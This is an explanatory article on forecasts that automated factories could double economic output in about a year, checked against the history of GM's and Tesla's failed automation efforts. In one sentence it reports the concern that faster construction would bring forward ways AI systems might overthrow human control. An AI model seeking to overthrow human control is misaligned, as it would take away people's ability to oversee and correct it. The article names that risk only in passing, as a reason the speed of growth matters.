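# What failed attempts at fully automated factories imply for forecasts of an AI-driven industrial explosion

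## What is an industrial explosion, and why do past factory failures matter to it?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar used the name in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note for Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. They describe the note as rough and express limited confidence in its methods. Other researchers have since made more detailed calculations, and some now find that output could double in about a year.

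Manufacturers have been trying to remove people from factories for more than forty years, and the best-known attempts went badly. This history matters to forecasts of an industrial explosion because they assume that all of industry will one day run without people.

### How the loop works

Economic growth is ordinarily limited by the supply of workers, which firms can't manufacture as they do machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses this limit to explain why investment is low today. More factories would be of little use because nobody would be free to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could do all the work, factory owners could use their output to build more machines and factories without waiting for new workers to grow up and be trained.

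Davidson and Hadshar imagine a set of factories that make parts for one another's machines, until together they can produce everything in the set. No single robot has to copy itself, but people must fill any gaps in what the set can do.

Parts of such a system already exist. Design World, an engineering magazine, described a complex of 22 factories in Japan where the manufacturer FANUC's robots build other robots around the clock with no people present. In September 2026, the Chinese carmaker XPeng opened a production line for humanoid robots, and it says more than 80 percent of the line's core processes are automated (Xinhua, *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). XPeng has since moved mass production to January 2027, on a line meant to finish a robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity (Faisal, *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading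 to the Factory Floor*, 2026). The first of these robots will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items rather than build more robots.

None of this has yet produced runaway growth. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that pace the stock doubles in about eight years. A robot that can assemble robots does not make robot production self-sustaining while people still have to mine the copper, wire the building and do most of the jobs a customer might want a robot to do.

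### Why it would start later than growth in AI software, and run more slowly

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin before an industrial explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks, and people leave records of how they do them in documents and on screens. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and the tasks themselves involve the difficulties of handling real objects.

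They also expect the physical loop to turn more slowly, at least initially. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it, whereas a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training a model, which currently takes months. The underlying technologies improve at different rates too. By their figures, the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. That range rests on Goldman Sachs estimates of falling robot costs, which are weak evidence because prices for a new product made in small batches can fall quickly for a while and then stop.

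Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) that self-improvement, though slower in physical industry than in software, is more likely to succeed there. Binder's work suggests one reason. AI researchers, whether human or AI, have to find a better method each time, and better methods may get harder to find. An economy that can manufacture its own workers can grow without new ideas by building more of what it has. New ideas would speed up that growth. If engineers made robots twice as easy to build, Davidson and Hadshar reason, the robot population would grow twice as fast.

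### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, and factory history bears on them very unequally.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems plan and direct physical work that people still do. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system could watch what they do, advise them in real time, and use the same data to work out how to reorganize whole plants. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. In their estimate, output roughly doubles as ordinary workers approach the level of the best, triples as ordinary firms approach the level of the best-run ones, and doubles again as people who have lost office jobs move into manual work. The tripling looks the most doubtful, because it comes from measured productivity gaps between firms, and part of such a gap reflects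 better equipment, which, as they acknowledge, AI planning would improve only slowly. This stage doesn't require a factory without people, so the failures of past automation have little bearing on it.

The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Once people are working about as efficiently as they can, further growth needs machines that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks where their advantage is largest until robots are better at those too. Many of the early machines may be humanoid, because existing equipment is designed for human bodies. Only at this stage can machines make more machines without human workers. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in the 2010s each attempted full automation inside a single plant, with much less capable machines.

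The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. Small things replicate faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit fly populations can double in days. Davidson and Hadshar take the fruit fly as proof that a replicator with a brain can double that quickly, and think the world's physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks. They concede that fruit flies are weak and not very clever. A fruit fly is far from a machine that could rebuild an economy, and the history of car plants is not evidence for or against closing that gap.

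They do not regard any of these stages as inevitable, since people may decide to stop. Speed matters to them partly because it determines how long anyone would have to decide. In a fast industrial explosion, a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage before others could respond. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Davidson and Hadshar add that many of the ways AI systems might overthrow human control depend on new physical infrastructure, so faster construction would bring that danger sooner. More factories would also mean more energy and chips for AI, and more equipment for research that depends on experiments.

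### A production line, and some terms

Final assembly is the stage of manufacturing at which parts are fitted into a product. In a washing machine plant, for example, presses stamp the steel cabinets and robots weld them, then workers fit the hoses, door seal, wiring and control panel as a conveyor carries each cabinet past. In car plants, final assembly involves more manual work than any other stage. Harbour and Schmidt, in *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots*, estimated that two-thirds of car-plant workers were in final assembly in 2018, while machines did more than 90 percent of the work in most paint shops. Final assembly includes intricate tasks such as connecting a car's wiring, and most lines handle several models in a mix that changes with demand.

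The designers of the washing-machine plant want it to finish one machine a minute, which is its planned capacity. Each station's cycle time, the time it takes to finish its task on one unit, is therefore also a minute. The plant will not reach this rate on its first day, because engineers will find parts that do not fit and stations that jam. The period between the first product and the planned rate is called the ramp-up.

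Now the company replaces ten people in final assembly with ten robots. Each robot is fast enough but jams once in every fifty machines, and a technician needs five minutes to clear the jam. With one such robot, fifty machines would take 55 minutes instead of 50. With ten in a row, and no spare stock between stations to keep the others busy, fifty machines take 100 minutes. The plant makes half of what its owners planned, although each robot completes 98 percent of its tasks without jamming. If people would have done the work better, or at lower total cost, the company has overautomated. IMD's *Tesla's problem* recounts that Elon Musk called "excessive automation" at Tesla a mistake and added that "humans are underrated".

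A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, meant to run with no people on the production floor. Most real cases involve only part of a factory. Machine shops often run unattended between shifts, after people have set up the work, but very few whole plants run that way all the time. Even when the floor is empty, people may monitor the work remotely and step in when an alert arrives, according to *Lights-out factory*, a page from Siemens, which sells automation software.

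Retained labor is all the work that people still do after automation, on site or remotely, such as the technician's work clearing jams. It can persist even in a plant that has automated very successfully. Siemens's electronics factory in Amberg, Germany, produces around 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with about the same number of workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026). Robotic arms weld, cut, assemble and inspect, and workers monitor and control them from computers.

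### What the two sides disagree about

Skeptics point to failed attempts at fully automated factories, most famously at General Motors and Tesla. The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, adds Adidas's "Speed Factories" in Germany and the United States and a Texas plant where Stanley Black & Decker made Craftsman tools. *The 'Dark Factory' Myth* (Nieves, 2026) argues that headlines about plants without people oversimplify what happens inside them. In 1985 the chairman of General Motors, Roger Smith, was impressed to have seen a robot pick up an egg, but the company's attempt at automation failed. That is some reason to discount the January 2026 announcement by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics had come.

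Those who expect an industrial explosion reply that earlier automation failed because the machines lacked intelligence. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, Binder writes, but they "could neither see nor think", so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Those arms could do skilled work as long as a competent person controlled them, and AI could now supply the control. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* similarly observes that robots once limited to repetitive motions can increasingly follow instructions and do new tasks. The BCG Henderson Institute, despite listing past failures, also expects the old barriers to fall within a few years, though as a consultancy it has something to gain from telling manufacturers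 to prepare.

The manipulators are good evidence that machines can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply or quickly, because, as Binder himself notes, firms used them only where a person could not be present. A robot in final assembly has to complete its task within the line's cycle time, thousands of times in a row, for less than a worker's wage.

Both camps expect manufacturing processes to change. Harbour and Schmidt thought that carmakers had already automated most of what they could, and that the next large gain would need new processes and new car designs. Binder also expects new processes, since engineers designed the present ones around human hands. The camps disagree about how much of the trouble came from the machines' lack of intelligence. The robots at Smith's factory could not tell one car model from another, and better perception would fix that. Better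 perception helps less when a line stops because each station depends on all the others, or because the product suits only human fingers. A person or an AI system then has to redesign the product and the plant.

### The date and the growth rate

Arguments about an industrial explosion often conflate when full automation becomes possible with how fast production grows after that.

Binder's calculations cover only the question about growth. In *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), the first part of a longer series, he assumes full automation and works out what follows. He says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He allows that they may be right, but says "it is a claim about technology rather than economics". A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, drew the natural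 conclusion that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

The distinction matters because a government preparing for an early, slow explosion would be badly prepared for a late, fast one, and vice versa. To use invented dates, suppose that full automation arrives in 2035 and output then doubles every three years, or that it arrives in 2045 and output then doubles every year. In both cases, output in 2050 is 32 times its starting level. But in 2045, output has already grown about tenfold in the early case and has not begun to grow in the late one. By 2055, output is about ten times larger in the late case.

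Robots' failures at final assembly are evidence about when an industrial explosion could start. Slow factory ramp-ups are evidence about both the start date and the growth rate, because they lengthen the lag between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing. Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which he thinks is trivial when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a one-time delay, but if every new generation of factories needs a long ramp-up, the delay recurs with each doubling, and growth stays slower for as long as that continues.

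The amount of work that still requires people affects the answers to both questions. The economists Jones and Tonetti model automation as a long series of tasks. They find that even when machines do most of the tasks, those left to slowly improving human labor hold back total output. Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. He estimates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. On that view, rapid growth could begin well before factories are fully automated, provided that the displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

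## How do forecasters calculate that an automated economy could double in about a year?

Forecasters who expect a one-year doubling compare the equipment that factories could make in a year with the equipment they already have. If the amounts are similar, the stock doubles in about a year. The forecasts differ in what they count as equipment and in how they measure what it can make. Each also relies on at least one number that is correct only if new or automated factories perform as planned, so accounting for past automation failures could change the result.

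### Dividing output by capital

Davidson and Hadshar make two short estimates for an economy in which AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work, with technology otherwise as it is today. The first divides the value that US manufacturers add in a year (their sales minus what they pay other firms for materials and services) by the value of their buildings and equipment. They give these figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both must be trillions, since a single large carmaker owns more than $5.4 billion of buildings and equipment. The ratio is 0.48 in either case.

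A dollar of manufacturing capital therefore yields 48 cents of output a year. Dividing capital by annual output gives the doubling time (their summary table inverts the fraction). If the original factories produced the whole second set themselves, they would need 2.1 years. If every new machine immediately began making more, doubling would take 1.4 years. Replacing worn-out equipment would lengthen both figures, and running the plants for more hours a week would shorten them.

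At present, people and machines earn that 48 cents together, and much of it goes to wages. To treat all of it as available for new machines, forecasters must assume that robots can replace the workers at little cost and that a plant will make as much per dollar of equipment without them. The second assumption fails in an overautomated factory, which holds more equipment and makes less with it.

The second estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Robots could not double every six weeks, though, because building robots takes more than labor, and the new robots need a factory with its own machines to work in. Davidson and Hadshar therefore adjust for the cost of the factory and the time it takes to build. If each of Binder's robots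 needed $200,000 of plant, an invented figure, the payback time would rise from six weeks to almost eleven months, and a three-month wait for the plant would bring it to about fourteen months. The price of the robot would account for only six weeks of that.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude from the two estimates that robots would at first take on the order of a year to double in number, "rather than a month or a decade", though their appendix also gives "a few years". They expect the real figure to be at the shorter end, because people would help and manufacturers could convert existing factories before building new ones. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Those precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because makers of a single product can draw steel, glass and power from a much larger, slow-growing economy, while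 an entire economy has no outside supplier.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up later, as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging from other industries, they guess that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They extend this trend over a billionfold increase in production, until the supply of sunlight limits the world to about 100 trillion robots. Even on their cautious assumption, the doubling time falls to a few days. They acknowledge that their extrapolation leaves out factories and infrastructure, which may get cheaper more slowly than robots.

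### Tracing every input through the economy

A ratio for manufacturing alone omits the mines, power stations and builders that factories depend on. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* covers the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. One entry might show how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Binder uses the tables for 2017, the most recent set, which distinguish about 400 industries.

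He uses the tables to compute the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. An imaginary economy with two industries illustrates the calculation. One makes steel, the other makes machines, and both use the same kind of machine.

A machine in the steelworks produces 40 tons of steel a year. A machine in the workshop builds one new machine a year, using ten tons of steel. Each new machine therefore takes a year of machine time in the workshop and a quarter of a year in the steelworks. An economy with 100 machines can build 80 a year if it puts 80 in the workshop and 20 in the steelworks. Any other split would leave either steel unused or the workshop short of it. If ten machines wear out each year, the net gain is 70, a growth rate of 0.70 a year. New machines start work at once, so growth compounds. The doubling time is 0.69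 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or just under a year.

If every machine makes half as much as its designers planned, the economy builds 40 machines a year and still loses ten, so the growth rate falls to 0.30 and doubling takes 2.3 years. If the machines instead work perfectly but stand idle for six months before they start, the growth rate is about 0.52 and doubling takes 16 months. Halving output slows growth more than a six-month delay in this example, because machines keep wearing out however little they produce.

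With hundreds of industries, Binder solves the same problem as an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. The term Ax is the part that industries use up in making other goods, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out capital. B gives the stock of capital that each dollar of yearly output requires, so gBx is the new capital needed to grow at the rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only value of g that lets all industries grow together in fixed proportions, with none shrinking to nothing. Factory performance affects B and D. If a plant makes half as much with the same equipment, its entries in both double.

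### What the input-output model finds

Binder's results depend on utilization, meaning how many hours equipment runs and how fully it is used during them. He takes the present level from surveys. He also considers an emergency level, at which all plants run day and night, as they might in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. He expects utilization in a robot economy to be somewhat higher than the emergency level. The rows below add one complication at a time to the calculation in *The AI industrial explosion*.

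| Assumptions so far | Growth per year, plants run as now | Doubling time | Growth per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labor, at a cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to start working | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
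| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of replacing workers lowers growth only a little, because Binder assumes that robots and computing are cheap. If both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That is a large effect, though Binder has said that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Even the lower rate is far above any in economic history.

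A shortage of oil would limit growth more than a shortage of metals. Binder calculates that making the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. He estimates that, at emergency utilization, an economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year and one running on nuclear power at 0.50, even before he allows for lags.

Binder assumes that equipment takes one month to start working and structures take six. The six months correspond to about a year of construction, because builders commit materials gradually and the average beam or pipe waits only half that time. Longer lags slow growth but don't stop it. If equipment took six months and structures two years, the growth rate would be 0.46 per year before the adjustment for mining and energy, a doubling time of 1.5 years. The equipment lag is meant to include transport, installation and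 commissioning (testing the equipment and putting it into service). But the calculation leaves out any ramp-up, so a plant goes from no output to full output on the day the lag ends.

The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Binder finds that the economy would double every 20 months if people instead reinvested half of what they produced. He thinks rivalry between companies and between countries would push reinvestment higher.

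The assumption about utilization is the most vulnerable to evidence from factory history. Binder's data describe plants staffed by people, and he assumes robots would keep the same equipment running at least as well. Raising utilization from present to emergency levels adds more to growth than the cost of robots subtracts. The column for present operation is more cautious because it reflects the breakdowns and changeovers of real American factories, but it still describes a slowly growing economy, where most plants have been running for years. In an economy that doubles every year, half the capital is less than a year old. If young plants produce much less than mature ones, the 2017 average is too high for every year of the explosion.

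The fastest-growing economy would also produce a different mix of goods from the present one. Machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to almost 20. Vehicles would make up about 6 percent. The record of car plants therefore applies directly to only a small part of Binder's economy. It applies to the rest only if robots face similar difficulties on building sites and in machine shops. Binder expects new processes and thinks they would raise growth above his figures. They could well do so once they worked, but they would lack the long record of ordinary use behind the 2017 data.

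### The first doubling takes longer

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only when its industries have the right proportions, and today's industries do not. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that make other machines. Binder models the transition as if a planner decided how to split each industry's output between consumption and investment. In this model, the first doubling of energy output takes roughly four to five years, and the second takes about two more. Electricity is slow to expand because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

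The estimate that an automated economy could double in a year thus applies only after several years of rebuilding, which begin only when machines can do all the work. A planner who can see the whole economy also never orders a plant that fails, or builds a power station before the factories that need it are ready. Investors would make such mistakes, though they might start investing in machine tools before full automation arrived, which would shorten the wait.

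### Turning car factories into robot factories

Other forecasters set aside the supply chain and estimate how many robots the car industry could make. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a newsletter post of rough notes by Todd, does this by weight. The world produces about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If carmakers could convert their capacity with 50 percent efficiency, they could produce about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, given enormous demand for robots that can truly replace workers.

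The calculation depends on the 50 percent figure, which Todd does not derive. He asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be, and warns that one component, such as a sensor, could hold it back. He calculates that without car factories, raising production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, even if output doubled annually. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make a build-up two to ten times faster than history suggests, which would cut the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5.

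One reader replied that factories rarely limit production. The reader argued that car plants rely on several layers of suppliers, while robots need precise joints and long calibration of the whole body, so going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. An anonymous comment is poor evidence for a date, but the objection to measuring by weight is a good one, because a kilogram of robot wrist and a kilogram of car door are very different to manufacture.

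*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a still faster build-up in a month-by-month scenario where AI companies automate their own research. By 2028, AI systems far more capable than any person are running special economic zones in the United States and China. They direct workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and at first people build the factories. By the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and trade with the outside world makes it grow faster.

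An appendix to *AI 2027* supports the scenario with two calculations. The first is based on the Second World War, when governments had car plants converted to make aircraft and tanks. In the scenario, AI manages a similar conversion about five times as fast. The forecasters call the factor of five a reasonable guess and stress how uncertain they are. The second calculation estimates the doubling time by comparing the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's plant in Shanghai produces about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh 1.5 million tons. The forecasters estimate the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has somewhat more than half the plant's floor area. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

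But a plant that makes its own weight in cars has not made another plant. The weight calculation leaves out the mills and mines that supply the plant's finished steel, batteries and chips. Binder's model counts those suppliers, so it is the better basis for estimating a doubling time. The weight calculation is also based on a mature plant at high output, run by thousands of people.

The forecasters have since revised their dates for AI, but not their figures for robots. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that AI was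 progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario. If robot production were delayed in proportion, it would reach a million a month between mid-2029 and the summer of 2030. The group's newer scenario, Plan A, does not settle when the robots would arrive, because it describes what the group would like to happen, not what it predicts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

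### Counting factories and gearboxes

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume much less than the other forecasts do. They suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 because robots become able to do most manual tasks, but that human engineers, managers and factory workers still run production. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, and estimate how quickly people could produce the first large generation of robots, which the other forecasts need before their loops can begin.

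Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière expect production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 without any jump in demand. Companies would then spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They had estimated 10 to 30 million based on wartime production, but lowered the range after examining factories and parts.

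The part in shortest supply is the precision gearbox, or reducer. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The design that Denain and Rivière analyze has six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry buys any.

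Reducer production can grow because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are investing heavily, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids. If demand jumped, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million.

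According to the same report, current supplies of servo motors, torque sensors, precision screws and several other parts would also each be too small for 5 million humanoids a year, though poor public data probably make those supplies look smaller than they are. These calculations are for a robot with simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers did the same, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers, so the same supply would make a third as many robots or fewer. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and that good software has allowed simple grippers to do precise work.

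Todd's billion robots, at six planetary reducers each, would need 2,000 times the present world output of that part. A new design might use other parts, but its makers would then have to develop them and build up production.

Denain and Rivière also assume that a factory will work roughly as planned when they estimate floor space. They base the estimate on RoboFab, a plant of the robot maker Agility that now produces about 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume that such a plant reaches 60 percent of the target, and calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 buildings the size of Tesla's Texas factory. At RoboFab's present output per square foot, it would take 12 to 40 times as much space. Present output understates what the plant could make, because Agility has had little reason to run it at full speed while few customers have useful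 work for humanoids. The output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume is also close to what car factories achieve, but no humanoid plant has yet matched those factories.

In the plausible case, humanoid production grows from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, doubling every six to eight months. Even this growth would not mean that the economy was doubling, because 10 million robots at Binder's price of $30,000 would cost $300 billion, well under 1 percent of world output. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier, although its total is not limited to humanoids.

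### The assumptions side by side

The forecasters' agreement on a doubling time of about a year is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd for the time needed to produce millions of robots, the *AI 2027* team largely endorses Forethought's treatment of an industrial explosion, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Binder's calculation deserves the most weight because it is the most detailed and uses its own data. The table compares the forecasts' assumptions.

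| Forecast | Main result | Full automation | Lag | Utilization | Retained labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots double in about a year at first | Yes | Time to build factories | Existing output per dollar of capital | None, though they expect people to help in practice |
| *The AI industrial explosion* | Economy doubles in 1.2 years if it reinvests everything | Yes | 1 month for equipment, 6 months for structures | Day and night, with realistic stops | None |
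| Todd | About 1 billion robots a year, perhaps in under 5 years | Robots can do many physical jobs | Included in the 5 years, with no separate ramp-up | Car capacity converts at 50 percent efficiency | Not specified |
| *AI 2027* | 1 million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Of cognitive work first, physical work later | Conversion about five times as fast as in the Second World War | That of a mature car plant | Many workers at first, directed by AI |
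| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 | No | Much of the first year goes to building factories | 60 percent of one plant's target | 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff for 10 million robots a year |

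## What happened when manufacturers tried to take people out of the factory?

A year after General Motors (GM) opened a showcase car plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, the plant ran at half its capacity. Tesla made less than 3 percent of the Model 3 cars that Musk had forecast for the second half of 2017. Even Denain and Rivière, the most cautious of the forecasters, assume that a robot factory reaches 60 percent of its target, and the GM and Tesla plants both started below that. Both recovered after the companies removed machines that did not work.

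### What General Motors wanted from robots, and what it spent

GM was the first company to install a robotic arm, in the 1960s, but in 1980 it still had only 302 robots. Japanese competition led it to plan for many more. In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to produce than a similar American one, according to a case study from the University of Texas, and many American executives attributed the difference to wages. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, warned the autoworkers' union that each extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical. In 1984 GM announced a "Factory of the Future" project. The company aimed to have 14,000 robots by the end of the decade, as Weber (2008) reports in *GM Centennial*, a history of its plants.

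Published totals for GM's spending range from $40 billion to $90 billion, partly because they cover different years. The best figure comes from GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on "the automotive business" (quoted in Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*). That figure covers GM's whole car business, not just robots. The University of Texas case study gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987, which paid for seven new factories and new equipment in old ones. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives the highest total, $90 billion over ten years. Smith expected GM to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989, which would bring the decade's total to about $80 billion, so the $90 billion is probably also a figure for all capital spending.

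Robots can have accounted for only a small part of any of these totals. If GM had bought all 14,000 at a hypothetical installed price of $200,000 each, it would have spent $2.8 billion. The University of Texas's *GM's Plants* reports that the Hamtramck plant cost $500 million and the equipment at a smaller plant in Saginaw, Michigan, cost $52 million. Together, that is about 1 percent of $45 billion. The Tuck case study treats nearly the whole sum as the cost of automation, which greatly overstates what the robots' failures could have cost.

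GM got little for the money. Internal reports in 1985 showed that four years of heavy spending had not changed the Japanese cost advantage. By 1986 GM had become the industry's high-cost producer, and its finance chief pointed out that the next $34.7 billion of spending would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan. GM's share of the American market also fell from 48 to 36 percent during Roger Smith's tenure, but buyers can leave a carmaker for reasons unrelated to its factories, so productivity is a better test. Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA found that GM's plants, which had long been less productive than Toyota's, declined further between 1984 and 1991, when the new equipment should have been raising productivity.

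### Saginaw: an axle plant with 42 workers

GM hoped to turn Vanguard, a small axle plant in Saginaw, into a lights-out factory. The plant began in the fall of 1986 with more than 50 robots in 12 assembly cells. Driverless carts moved the parts, and an automated warehouse stored them. GM planned for only 42 hourly workers across two shifts, with nobody on the third. That works out to more than $1.2 million of equipment per worker.

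Some of this equipment worked well. Weber reports that in tests in 1987, the plant switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes. In 1988 it began making axles and components for vehicles that GM sold. But it never ran lights-out, and GM closed it in August 1992, after transferring some of its techniques to other plants.

The Economist gives a bleaker account, in which Saginaw's robots could not fit bumpers or paint properly. But Saginaw was an axle plant, so it had no bumpers to fit. Those faults almost certainly occurred at one of GM's car assembly plants, most likely Hamtramck, where other writers describe very similar ones. The robots that could not tell one car model from another were probably there too. The location matters because Saginaw is the closest GM came to removing people altogether, and the evidence that its machines were hopeless is weaker than the popular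 story suggests.

The closure is also hard to interpret. The Economist reports that costs ran far over budget, and Weber lists the plant among GM's failed concepts. But GM had built it as a test facility, and companies do close test facilities when they have learned what they can. GM also lost $23 billion in 1992, so it had reason to cut an experiment even if it was going tolerably well. The missed goal is clearer evidence. GM had nearly six years, a simple product compared with a car, and a plant designed from the start for automation, and it still needed people there.

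### Hamtramck: half of capacity, then a recovery

Hamtramck was a much larger project. GM opened the 3.5-million-square-foot plant in 1985 to build Cadillacs, with about 2,000 programmable devices, including 260 robots and 50 driverless carts. GM staffed it with a new workforce, so it was never a lights-out factory. According to Lean Blog, Toyota adviser Susumu Uchikawa had warned GM against combining new workers with so much untested automation.

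The automotive analyst Maryann Keller's account in *Rude Awakening*, retold in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, describes robots painting each other instead of cars. Computers sent the wrong instructions, so body parts went onto the wrong cars, and the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software errors. University of Texas' *Results*, a summary of press reports from the time, adds that robots smashed into cars and took one another apart, and that the driverless carts often broke down. The plant's monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots.

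People still tell the stories about robots painting each other because they are funny, but after so much retelling nobody can say how often it happened. The stopped line and the lost output matter more. Hamtramck was still at half capacity one year after it opened. Tuck reports that other GM plants also ran at 50 percent because of faults in their computer systems, so Hamtramck was not an isolated case.

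In the earlier two-industry example, a shortfall that large more than doubled the economy's doubling time. But Hamtramck's shortfall did not last, and a forecaster who treated it as permanent would be ignoring the plant's later recovery.

The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that production and efficiency improved once GM removed all the "unproved and misapplied technology", but he gave more credit to the workers. In 1989 the plant set aside 20,000 square feet where assemblers could try out new designs before production began and suggest changes. After the assemblers' first look at the new Cadillac Seville and Eldorado, engineers made almost 300 modifications. Cadillac also redesigned parts to make them easier to fit. Replacing nuts and bolts with snap-in fasteners cut the number of fasteners in the Seville's bumper system from 217 on the 1990 model to 34 on the 1992 model.

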